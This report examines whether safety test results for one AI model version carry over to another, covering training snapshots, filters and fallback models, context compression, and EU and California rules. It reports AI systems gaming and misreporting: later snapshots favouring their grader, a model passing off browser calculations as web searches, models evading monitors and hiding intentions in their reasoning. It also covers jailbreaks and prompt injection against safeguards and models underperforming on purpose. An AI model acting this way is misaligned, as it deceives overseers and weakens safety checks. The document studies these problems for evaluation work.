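Results from a more capable model can safely be used only to set an upper limit on a smaller sibling's capabilities. The more capable model can also be better at recognizing harmful requests, so its refusal rate may overstate how often the smaller one refuses. OpenAI has published separate results for siblings in some cases. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after first publishing the card. When it updated the two smaller models in October, it issued a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment.

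### How far behaviour moves between versions

Researchers can measure what training itself changes by comparing snapshots from one run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

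Testing an early snapshot from that run would therefore have understated how inclined the later model was to please its grader. The result is good evidence that continued reinforcement learning can change a model's motives as well as its skills. It is weaker evidence about released models, because the run had no safety training and the researchers had to train the beliefs into each version before testing it.

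With two snapshots, a tester can try to project a trend to the release. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at training steps t₁ and t₂, and the release is at step t₃, the projection is:

release rate ≈ r₂ + (r₂ − r₁) × (t₃ − t₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

If a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests at step 1,000 and 93 percent at step 2,000, linear extrapolation gives 94.5 percent at step 2,500. Extrapolating increases the sampling error, in this example to about 1.6 times that of a single measurement. It also assumes that the remaining training will continue the same trend, but developers often make targeted changes near the end. Extrapolation would not have predicted the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that refused every request after SecureBio's report.

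Successive releases allow a less precise comparison because much more changes between them. xAI ran the same automated audit on three generations of Grok, with Grok 4.20 in single-agent mode.

| Unwanted behaviour in xAI's audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helped with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helped when the system prompt encouraged misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
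| Endorsed a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Acted against its user | 23% | 22% | 14% |

Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4 on most of these measures, and Grok 4.20 recovered on most of them, so a newer version is not reliably safer. xAI gives no confidence intervals, and small differences such as 16 versus 18 percent could be chance. The rise from 16 to 32 percent on harmful system prompts is less likely to be chance. xAI describes it as a side effect of better instruction following. OpenAI had considered the same kind of improvement in o1 too minor to require new dangerous-capability tests.

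Better instruction following can also improve safety scores. xAI suggests it as a possible reason Grok 4.20 was dishonest on 27 percent of questions in its deception test, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. A developer who knows only that a late change improved instruction following therefore cannot predict whether a given safety score will rise or fall.

OpenAI's recent models show smaller reversals. On difficult prompts about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 92.6 percent in GPT-5.1 to 96.1 percent in GPT-5.2 and 98.7 percent in GPT-5.4, then fell to 95.9 percent in GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that most of GPT-5.5's declines were not statistically significant. The change from o1-preview to o1 was much larger. When questions about social groups did not give enough information for an answer, o1-preview responded correctly 63 percent of the time and o1 did so 96 percent of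 the time.

Inferring such changes from successive system cards is risky. In GPT-5.4's own card, Apollo reported that the model showed awareness of being tested 21.3 percent of the time, but the GPT-5.5 card gives 17.3 percent for a pre-release snapshot of GPT-5.4. The difference could come from a different snapshot or a different way of counting. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that its prompts and graders change. A sound comparison runs every version through the same test at the same time, so developers need to keep the old snapshots.

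### When the earlier version behaved worse

Sometimes an earlier snapshot shows more alarming behavior than the released model. Anthropic, for example, saw severe incidents in earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Later training may have removed the tendency behind these incidents before release, or it may only have taught the model to avoid situations that resemble them or to behave well when it suspects a test.

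The developer first needs to know whether its test can still produce the behaviour in the old snapshot. OpenAI's replay method would suit this check. The company has extended the method from conversations to internal coding sessions by simulating the replies of outside tools. The simulation is fairly convincing, since GPT-5.4 Thinking was right 52.5 percent of the time when it had to pick the real session from a pair, which is close to chance.

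Suppose the old snapshot repeats the behaviour in 30 of 1,000 replays and the release in none. By the rule of three, the release's rate in that situation is probably below 0.3 percent, about a tenth of the old snapshot's measured 3 percent. If the old snapshot never repeats the behaviour either, which can easily happen when the behaviour is rare, the release's result is almost no evidence that the behaviour has become less common. If an incident occurred once in 100,000 sessions, a tester would need about 300,000 comparable sessions without a repeat to show that the rate had probably fallen.

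Even a successful replay test covers only the situation in which the incident happened, and the developer may have trained on that situation. New situations with the same temptation are a better test of whether the cause is gone. OpenAI's cards contain a poor and a good example of this kind of testing, both involving attacks. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, the prompts for testing resistance to injected instructions came from the same data as the training prompts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results therefore do not measure resistance to new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that was not used in training.

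A model's written reasoning can help show whether it no longer considers the behaviour or considers it and holds back. But the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A released model that writes less about its intentions could therefore look repaired even if its behaviour has not changed.

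For a more demanding test, the developer can fine-tune copies of the release on a few examples of the old behaviour and count how many it takes to bring the behaviour back. A snapshot from before the behaviour first appeared can serve as a control. If the release needs far fewer examples than the control, later training probably suppressed the behaviour without removing what produced it, as often happens when developers try to make a model unlearn knowledge. If both need the same number, that is evidence of removal, though the release might still show the behaviour in a situation that neither the tests nor the fine-tuning examples covered.

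Researchers with access to the weights can also look for the cause directly. If suppressing certain activations in the old snapshot stops the behaviour, they can test whether strengthening the corresponding activations in the released model brings it back. A positive result would show that the mechanism is still there, but a negative result is less informative because later training may have moved the mechanism to another layer or direction.

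## Same weights, different product: filters, serving software and later updates

Two products can run the same weights and still behave differently, because prompts, filters and serving software also affect what users get. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organizations. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and attempts to copy the model by distillation.

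### Who answers a flagged request

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, what happens next depends on how the user accessed the model, according to Anthropic's system card for the pair.

| Way of reaching Fable 5 | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|
| Claude's website and apps | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, and the user gets a notice |
| Developer interface (API), default setting | The request fails, with a reason for the refusal |
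| API with fallback switched on | A designated model such as Opus 4.8 answers, and the response records the switch |

At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. In the other sessions, it considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's. That average is a poor guide to how often the filters triggered for users whose work they cover. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely have received an answer from Fable 5 itself.

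The two models behind the name "Fable 5" differ greatly in their ability to do security work. On a test of writing working exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. The Mythos 5 figure is the right upper limit for an attacker who gets past the filters, while the Opus 4.8 figure is a better guide for a customer who does not try to.

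The product's rate for any behaviour is therefore a mixture:

product rate = (1 − f) × Fable's rate on requests that pass + f × the fallback model's rate on flagged requests

Here f is the share of requests that the filters flag. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In coding tests with additional protections switched on, these attacks succeeded in 0.41 percent of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8. If these rates held for both flagged and unflagged requests, a product that passed 5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 would have an attack success rate of 0.49 percent. If it passed half of them, the rate would be 1.25 percent, about three times that of Mythos 5. An injected instruction that resembles hacking is more likely than an ordinary request to trigger the cybersecurity filter, so f may be high in these cases.

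### What Anthropic carried from one product to the other

Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests only on Mythos 5, to avoid mixing the filters' effect with the model's response, and concluded that the results also apply to Fable 5. This reasoning is sound for a claim about the weights, but it doesn't account for the fallback model. For version 5.1, Anthropic ran the tests with fallback in place.

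Anthropic also carried over its alignment assessment from Mythos 5 to Fable 5. It found that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8, and expected the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. The results of one comparison, run without system prompts, are consistent with this. Fable 5, with its filters and fallback switched on, gave harmless replies to 96.94 percent of harmful requests. Mythos 5, without them, did so for 97.09 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

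Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) asked for a further check in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, because a model that knows its name is Fable and that filters surround it might behave differently from one that believes it is Mythos. Running the same scenarios under both names would be an easy way to test this.

For version 5.1, Anthropic also ran about 720 audit scenarios on the complete system, with filters and fallback to older models turned on. Fallback made results slightly worse on several measures because the older models are less aligned. Those models are also less able to help with serious harm, so a slightly worse misuse score doesn't necessarily mean the product is more dangerous.

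Most attackers who tested Fable 5's cybersecurity filters faced them on a different model, Opus 4.8. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar protections on that model. They found two jailbreaks for individual tasks and none that worked across tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Both models used the same text classifier, but another component reads the model's activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate version of that component for Opus 4.8. The public competition is therefore good evidence about the text classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5's protections as a whole.

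Britain's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within hours it had a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it had not yet reliably gotten it to carry out a complete attack.

### Whom a system prompt protects

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than some earlier models. Before release, the company responded by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product.

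| Harmless or appropriate replies | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, single harmful requests | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Fable 5, long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 58% | 96% |
| Fable 5.1, single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5.1, long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

The margins of error for the long conversations are as large as 14 points, but the differences between the columns are much larger. The fix also led to few refusals of harmless requests. Fable 5 refused 0.49 percent of them with the claude.ai prompt and 0.01 percent without it.

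The new prompt applies only on claude.ai. Another company's app that uses the same weights will have similar instructions only if that company writes them, which Anthropic encourages developers to do. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model on the API may still name one that has closed. Even on claude.ai the fix was partial, because the prompt had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping.

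How a new version compares with the old one can also depend on the interface. On the API without a system prompt, the share of harmful replies to single requests rose from 3.1 percent for Fable 5 to 5.3 percent for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, the 5.1 card gives almost the same share for both, just under half a percent. A developer who relied on the claude.ai result would miss the rise on the API. The API figure for Fable 5 included Anthropic's production filters, while the one for Fable 5.1 did not. Without filters on either side, the rise is similar, from 2.9 percent for Mythos 5 to 5.3 percent for Fable 5.1. In production, the filters reduce some of the newer model's weaknesses on the API too.

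### The dispute over election answers

A disagreement of this kind became public before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States. NPR reported it that month in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters". A test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had found that 14 percent of the answers they gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's.

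Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in general, given how much the claude.ai prompt changes other results. It would not make the API result irrelevant, since voters may also use apps built on the API. But if the web results were comparable, the objection fails for this test. To show that they were, the nonprofit would need to put the same questions to both interfaces at about the same time and set an equivalence margin beforehand. With 20 percent churn, ruling out a difference of 5 points would take about 686 questions.

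Anthropic's election tests do not settle the dispute. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately in 90 percent of long election conversations on the API, and Fable 5.1 in 88 percent on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error. The tests measure whether the model helps with election manipulation, so a model could score well by refusing to write disinformation and still give the wrong registration deadline.

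### Safeguards that changed after release

Fable 5's safeguards changed within two days of its release. The original system card, which thezvi quotes, described hidden measures against users developing frontier AI models. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective for their requests through altered prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA adapters), rather than visibly passing the requests to Opus 4.8. With an adapter attached, the weights would no longer have been strictly the same for those requests.

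Anthropic chose hidden measures because users can probe a visible filter to learn how to avoid it, so a visible filter has to block more harmless requests to remain effective. After strong criticism, Anthropic called the hidden measures "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced them with a visible fallback.

Anthropic had disclosed that these measures existed, but users could not tell when they were active. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, an outsider would have to send about 10,000 typical requests to have a 95 percent chance that at least one was affected, and would still have to recognize it.

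Other changes are harder to trace. In June, Anthropic measured Fable 5's harmless-reply rate on claude.ai as 98.51 percent. The September card for version 5.1 gives 99.54 percent for the same model, which means less than a third as many harmful replies. The API figure is the same in both cards. An improved system prompt could explain the claude.ai difference, but so could a change in the test, since Anthropic notes that it routinely updates its evaluations. The June card describes the claude.ai results as a snapshot in time because prompts and filters change on a different schedule from models.

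The current version keeps the same arrangement with different fallback models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. API customers have to configure fallback themselves. In the page's benchmark table, most scores come from Fable 5.2 with safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores come from Mythos 5.2. The table labels these scores, but a reader who overlooks the labels would expect Fable to have abilities that its filters are meant to block.

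### When the software compresses the request

Serving software can also change what reaches the model. *Context compression* saves computation by using a separate network, an encoder, to turn a long text into a shorter series of vectors, which the model reads instead of the words. Developers train the encoder to preserve the text's meaning. Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether compression also preserves refusals in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*

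Such systems usually compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, so the model received none of it as text. They used two encoder designs, ICAE and ARC, with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests the chat models refused, first as ordinary text and then compressed.

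| Model and encoder | Their own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons. In the two ICAE models, Nguyen and Lin also measured how far each prompt moved the activations along a refusal direction. Harmful requests that moved the activations strongly towards refusal when given as text no longer did so when compressed, probably because the encoder's training did not reward it for preserving whatever triggers a refusal.

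Their proposed repair, *Memory Steering*, edits the compressed vectors before the model reads them:

1. Compress each training prompt twice, once as it is and once with a note that it violates the model's safety guidelines.
2. Average the difference between the two versions at each position. This is the change that signals a refusal.
3. Train a small classifier, the gate, to estimate the probability p that a vector carries harmful intent.
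4. Add α × p × the average difference to each vector, where α sets the strength.

Without the gate, the edit also made the models refuse many harmless requests. With the gate, Mistral-7B v0.2 at α = 2 refused 57.5 percent of HarmBench requests, the same as its rate on ordinary text. At the same strength, it refused 81.2 percent of AdvBench requests, 18 points above its rate on text. The repair therefore restores refusals but not the original model's behaviour, so the steered version would need its own safety tests. The repair also works only for encoders, such as ICAE, that produce a fixed number of vectors.

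The experiment is a stress test of small models, not a measurement of any commercial service. Nguyen and Lin did not report how accurately the encoders preserved these particular requests, so the models may have misread some of them. The results are still a good reason to test a product through the same path that users' requests take, because a developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary text would not have seen any of them.

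### How outsiders can identify the model

Someone outside the company sees only replies, but replies can reveal a change of model. The basic tool is a *two-sample test*. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference copy, then asks whether both sets could come from one distribution. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

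MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the reference, y and y′ are replies from the service, k scores how similar two replies are, and E is the average. Suppose k is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. If the reference answers "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent, while the service answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, then MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. If the distributions were the same, MMD² would be zero. To check whether chance could produce the measured value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the source labels on the replies and recalculates MMD².

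Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4 percent. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta released.

A dishonest provider could recognize such a test by its repeated prompts and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test designed to avoid this, with prompts that can look like ordinary traffic. The tester scores a reply from the service and finds its rank among replies from a local copy of the genuine model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly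 over many prompts.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-based tests for model substitution need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that ordinary variation between runs undermines comparisons of token probabilities. It recommends secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

Both MMD and rank tests need a reference copy. Outsiders do not have one for closed models such as Claude, but they can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token and averages the probabilities that the service reports. This could detect one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Many services do not report probabilities, but *Token-Efficient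 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, because a small change to the model easily alters which one it outputs. Such prompts were easy to find for models that answer without a reasoning stage.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. If a service sends a random share f of requests to another model, MMD² falls to f² times its value under full substitution. At 5 percent, that is 1/400 of the full value, and the tester needs roughly 400 times as many replies. Fable 5's filters act on the content of requests rather than at random, so a tester might never trigger them with everyday prompts but would detect the fallback almost at once with biology questions.

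A positive result does not identify the cause, because a new system prompt or sampling setting can also change the replies. To find out whether safety has changed, the tester still has to measure the behaviour in question on both versions.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they hold records of how people use their products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, uses these records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once it is in the product:

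1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed AI grader. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

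The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made retrospective forecasts for two earlier releases.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the subset where it could also be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests were right 54 percent of the time. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

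The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and even a crude forecast would get much of the ordering right. A stricter test compares the simulation with assuming that rates stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and was not better overall. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories, so the method is most useful for noticing large changes.

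The forecast was worst for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation matched the product, so any remaining difference came from the test environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. If the environment had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect their sampling software, which differed from the production version and which they have since corrected.

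Rates also changed while a single model was deployed. The median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came between models. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people asked may explain part of the variation within a deployment. A rate measured in a product's first week can be out of date a month later.

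The replayed conversations looked realistic to a detector based on GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations, and its rate for the replayed ones was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. Realism is harder for agents, whose tools depend on files and services that have since changed. In the replays of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, a judge at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The judge's choices split nearly evenly only after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

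Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to determine whether a particular release is safe.

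The forecasts apply only to the part of the product that supplied the conversations. The main study excluded API and business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it does not show how the same weights behave in those settings. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

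## What a lab should require before it relies on a stand-in

Existing rules mostly require developers to disclose which model they tested, or let them decide whether two models are close enough. They give little guidance on how to decide this.

### What STREAM requires of a model report

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its criterion 3(i) covers the version of the model that developers tested, and has four parts:

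- **A.** The report identifies which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or makes clear that none was.
- **B.** If any tested version was not the deployed one, the report specifies which versions had the full set of deployment safeguards and which had fewer.
- **C.** If a test did not include the deployed model at all, the report estimates how far at least one tested version differs from it in capability.
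- **D.** The results of each test carry labels that match these descriptions.

A report that meets parts A and B gets partial credit. Full credit also requires C and D.

Part C comes closest to requiring a transfer test, but a developer can satisfy it without running one. McCaslin and colleagues note that no well-established method exists for estimating the difference, so they accept a brief qualitative description. OpenAI's brief explanation of how o1 changed after testing would probably come close to meeting part C. Part C covers only capability, so a report could get full credit without mentioning whether refusals had changed.

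McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. The results for o1 support this, because the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. Helpful-only training may therefore have reduced the model's ability, in which case the helpful-only version's score would not be a safe upper limit on what the deployed model can do.

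*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which include a full account of how testers tried to get the model's best performance. OpenAI's report also varied by test, at least partly meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but 8 of 22 for another. These totals combine all the criteria, so they don't show how well developers identified the versions they had tested.

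### "Similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a rule for using one model's assessment to support another. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

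The rule compares a new model with a *safe reference model*. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a model can be a reference for a particular risk, such as biological weapons, if:

1. it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report;
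2. the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a developer's own models; and
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if:

1. the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm;
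2. its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk; and
3. there are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is materially higher.

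The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025, unofficial web edition) exempts the developer of a qualifying model from several requirements. The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards to the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of that report. To use these exemptions, the developer must justify to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions, and it still has to run its own evaluations.

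For these comparisons, the Code defines a "model" as a single version, so a developer could apply the rule to a compressed copy. The benchmark condition would give little protection, because only a higher score counts against the new version. That makes sense for a limit on capability, but it would miss builds like Kadadekar's nine hidden-danger ones, which kept their quality scores while losing many of their refusals. The condition on differences could catch such a loss, but it covers only *known* differences, so a lab that never measures refusals on its 4-bit build would have no such loss to report. The web edition requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, while the official text requires only "relevant" ones. Zacherl notes that the official text prevails, and neither wording mentions refusals.

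The Code doesn't define "negligible" either. If two equally capable versions are tested on ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one scores no higher on any of them is about one in 1,000. In most cases the result therefore depends on the allowance for error, and a developer that chooses the allowance after seeing the scores has a lot of control over the result.

The conditions may also allow a chain of comparisons. A reference model needs a completed assessment, but the assessment doesn't have to involve outside evaluators. A model that skipped outside evaluation could then become the reference for the next model, and small increases could add up. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the clause broad and gives the example of a developer that trains three sibling models and releases them together.

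The Code requires a developer to update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer has materially changed the model. The Code is stricter about deliberate changes, for which the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Compression is not among the Code's examples, although the list is open-ended. The rule can be hard to apply because a developer may have to test the changed model to find out whether the change is material.

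### California's law and OpenAI's frameworks

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the developer can publish the report at the same time as it deploys the model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that the report must summarize the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

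The size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect on safety. The claude.ai system prompt changed Claude's behaviour far more than rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually does, even though the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. A developer that judges whether a change is "substantial" by how much of the model it alters could report the wrong changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring the most serious capabilities for each covered deployment. OpenAI now releases models more often, so it relies on automated tests that it can run quickly and periodically checks them against more thorough ones. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

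In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the California law and the EU Code. In this framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This record would be a natural place to list the changes that require a new transfer test.

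Anthropic and Google have their own frameworks, but as signatories they have also committed to the Code's conditions for reference models and its rule on deliberate changes.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is this report's own proposal. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

1. **Identify both models exactly.** Record a cryptographic hash of each weight file (a short code that changes if the file does), the numerical format and how it was made, the serving software, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and reasoning mode. List every change between the two.

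2. **State the claim type and the margin before testing.** Set the margin at the largest shift that would leave the release decision unchanged. For a rate, it applies in both directions. For a ceiling, the only concern is that the shipped model might be more capable. Choose the important categories of harm now and give each its own margin. If the models must pass in five independent categories and each test has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of passing all five is only 33 percent. To raise it to 80 percent, each category needs about half as many prompts again.

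3. **Run cheap tests on the shipped model itself.** Automated tests of refusals, bias and general ability belong here. A direct result needs no argument about transfer.

4. **For costly tests, compare the two models on paired prompts.** Expert red teaming is the usual example. Replay the experts' attempts on both models, score them the same way, and have people label a sample without knowing which model wrote which reply. Include the attempts that failed. Attacks that worked every time on the original can only do as well or worse on the shipped model, so a replay of successes alone would make the shipped model look safer. Even the full set favours it somewhat, since the experts adapted their attacks to the original, so they should also spend a short time attacking the shipped model afresh. Run the same prompts on a null build. If the change has no milder version to serve as one, run the original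 again with different batching.

5. **Add prompts aimed at what the change is known to disturb.** Analyse them separately, because a few hundred such prompts can disappear in an average over thousands of ordinary ones.

| Difference between the models | Prompts to add |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Requests that the original only narrowly refuses, languages other than English, knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove |
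| Pruning | Jailbreaks, with incoherent replies counted separately |
| Distillation | Harmful requests on subjects missing from the teacher's replies |
| Late post-training | Harmful system prompts, and tasks the earlier version failed because it misread instructions |
| Filters or a fallback model | Requests that the filters flag, and harmless requests close to them |
| A different system prompt | Long conversations on subjects that the old prompt covered |
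| More computing per answer | The hardest tests of dangerous capabilities |

6. **Include a variant known to differ.** Without one, a lab can't tell whether two models are alike or the test is too blunt to separate them. A helpful-only model is usually too easy to detect. A better control differs by slightly more than the margin. One way to make it is to average the weights of the original and the helpful-only version, and to adjust the mixture on other prompts until compliance has risen by the right amount. This control shows that the test can detect a general loss of refusals, but not that it would detect every other kind of change.

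7. **Name the changes that trigger retesting.** These should include new weights, a new numerical format, different serving software, and changes to the system prompt, filters, tools or reasoning budget. A small change may need only the cheap tests and the targeted prompts. Compare each new version with the model that went through the costly tests, not with the last version that passed. Otherwise, five changes that each shift a rate by 1.5 points could pass a 2-point margin one after another and add up to 7.5 points.

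8. **Publish the result.** Give the four counts of the paired table, the margin, the interval and the results for both control models, and include comparisons that failed or were undetermined. Where it is safe, release some of the prompts with the original's replies, so that people who make their own builds can repeat the comparison.

Step 4 applies mainly to rates. The other types of claim need different evidence.

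| Claim type | Minimum evidence before using the stand-in's result |
|---|---|
| Rate | A paired comparison in which the interval for the shift lies within the margin, both overall and in each category named beforehand |
| Ceiling | Results showing that the stand-in is at least as capable on harmless tasks from the same field, with the same tools and computing, and a separate argument that testers got close to its best performance |
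| Possibility | One reproduced case and a plausible way for the behaviour to arise in a real model. To claim that the shipped model does it, a case from the shipped model |
| Mechanism | An intervention on the shipped model that has the predicted effect, and a control intervention that does not |
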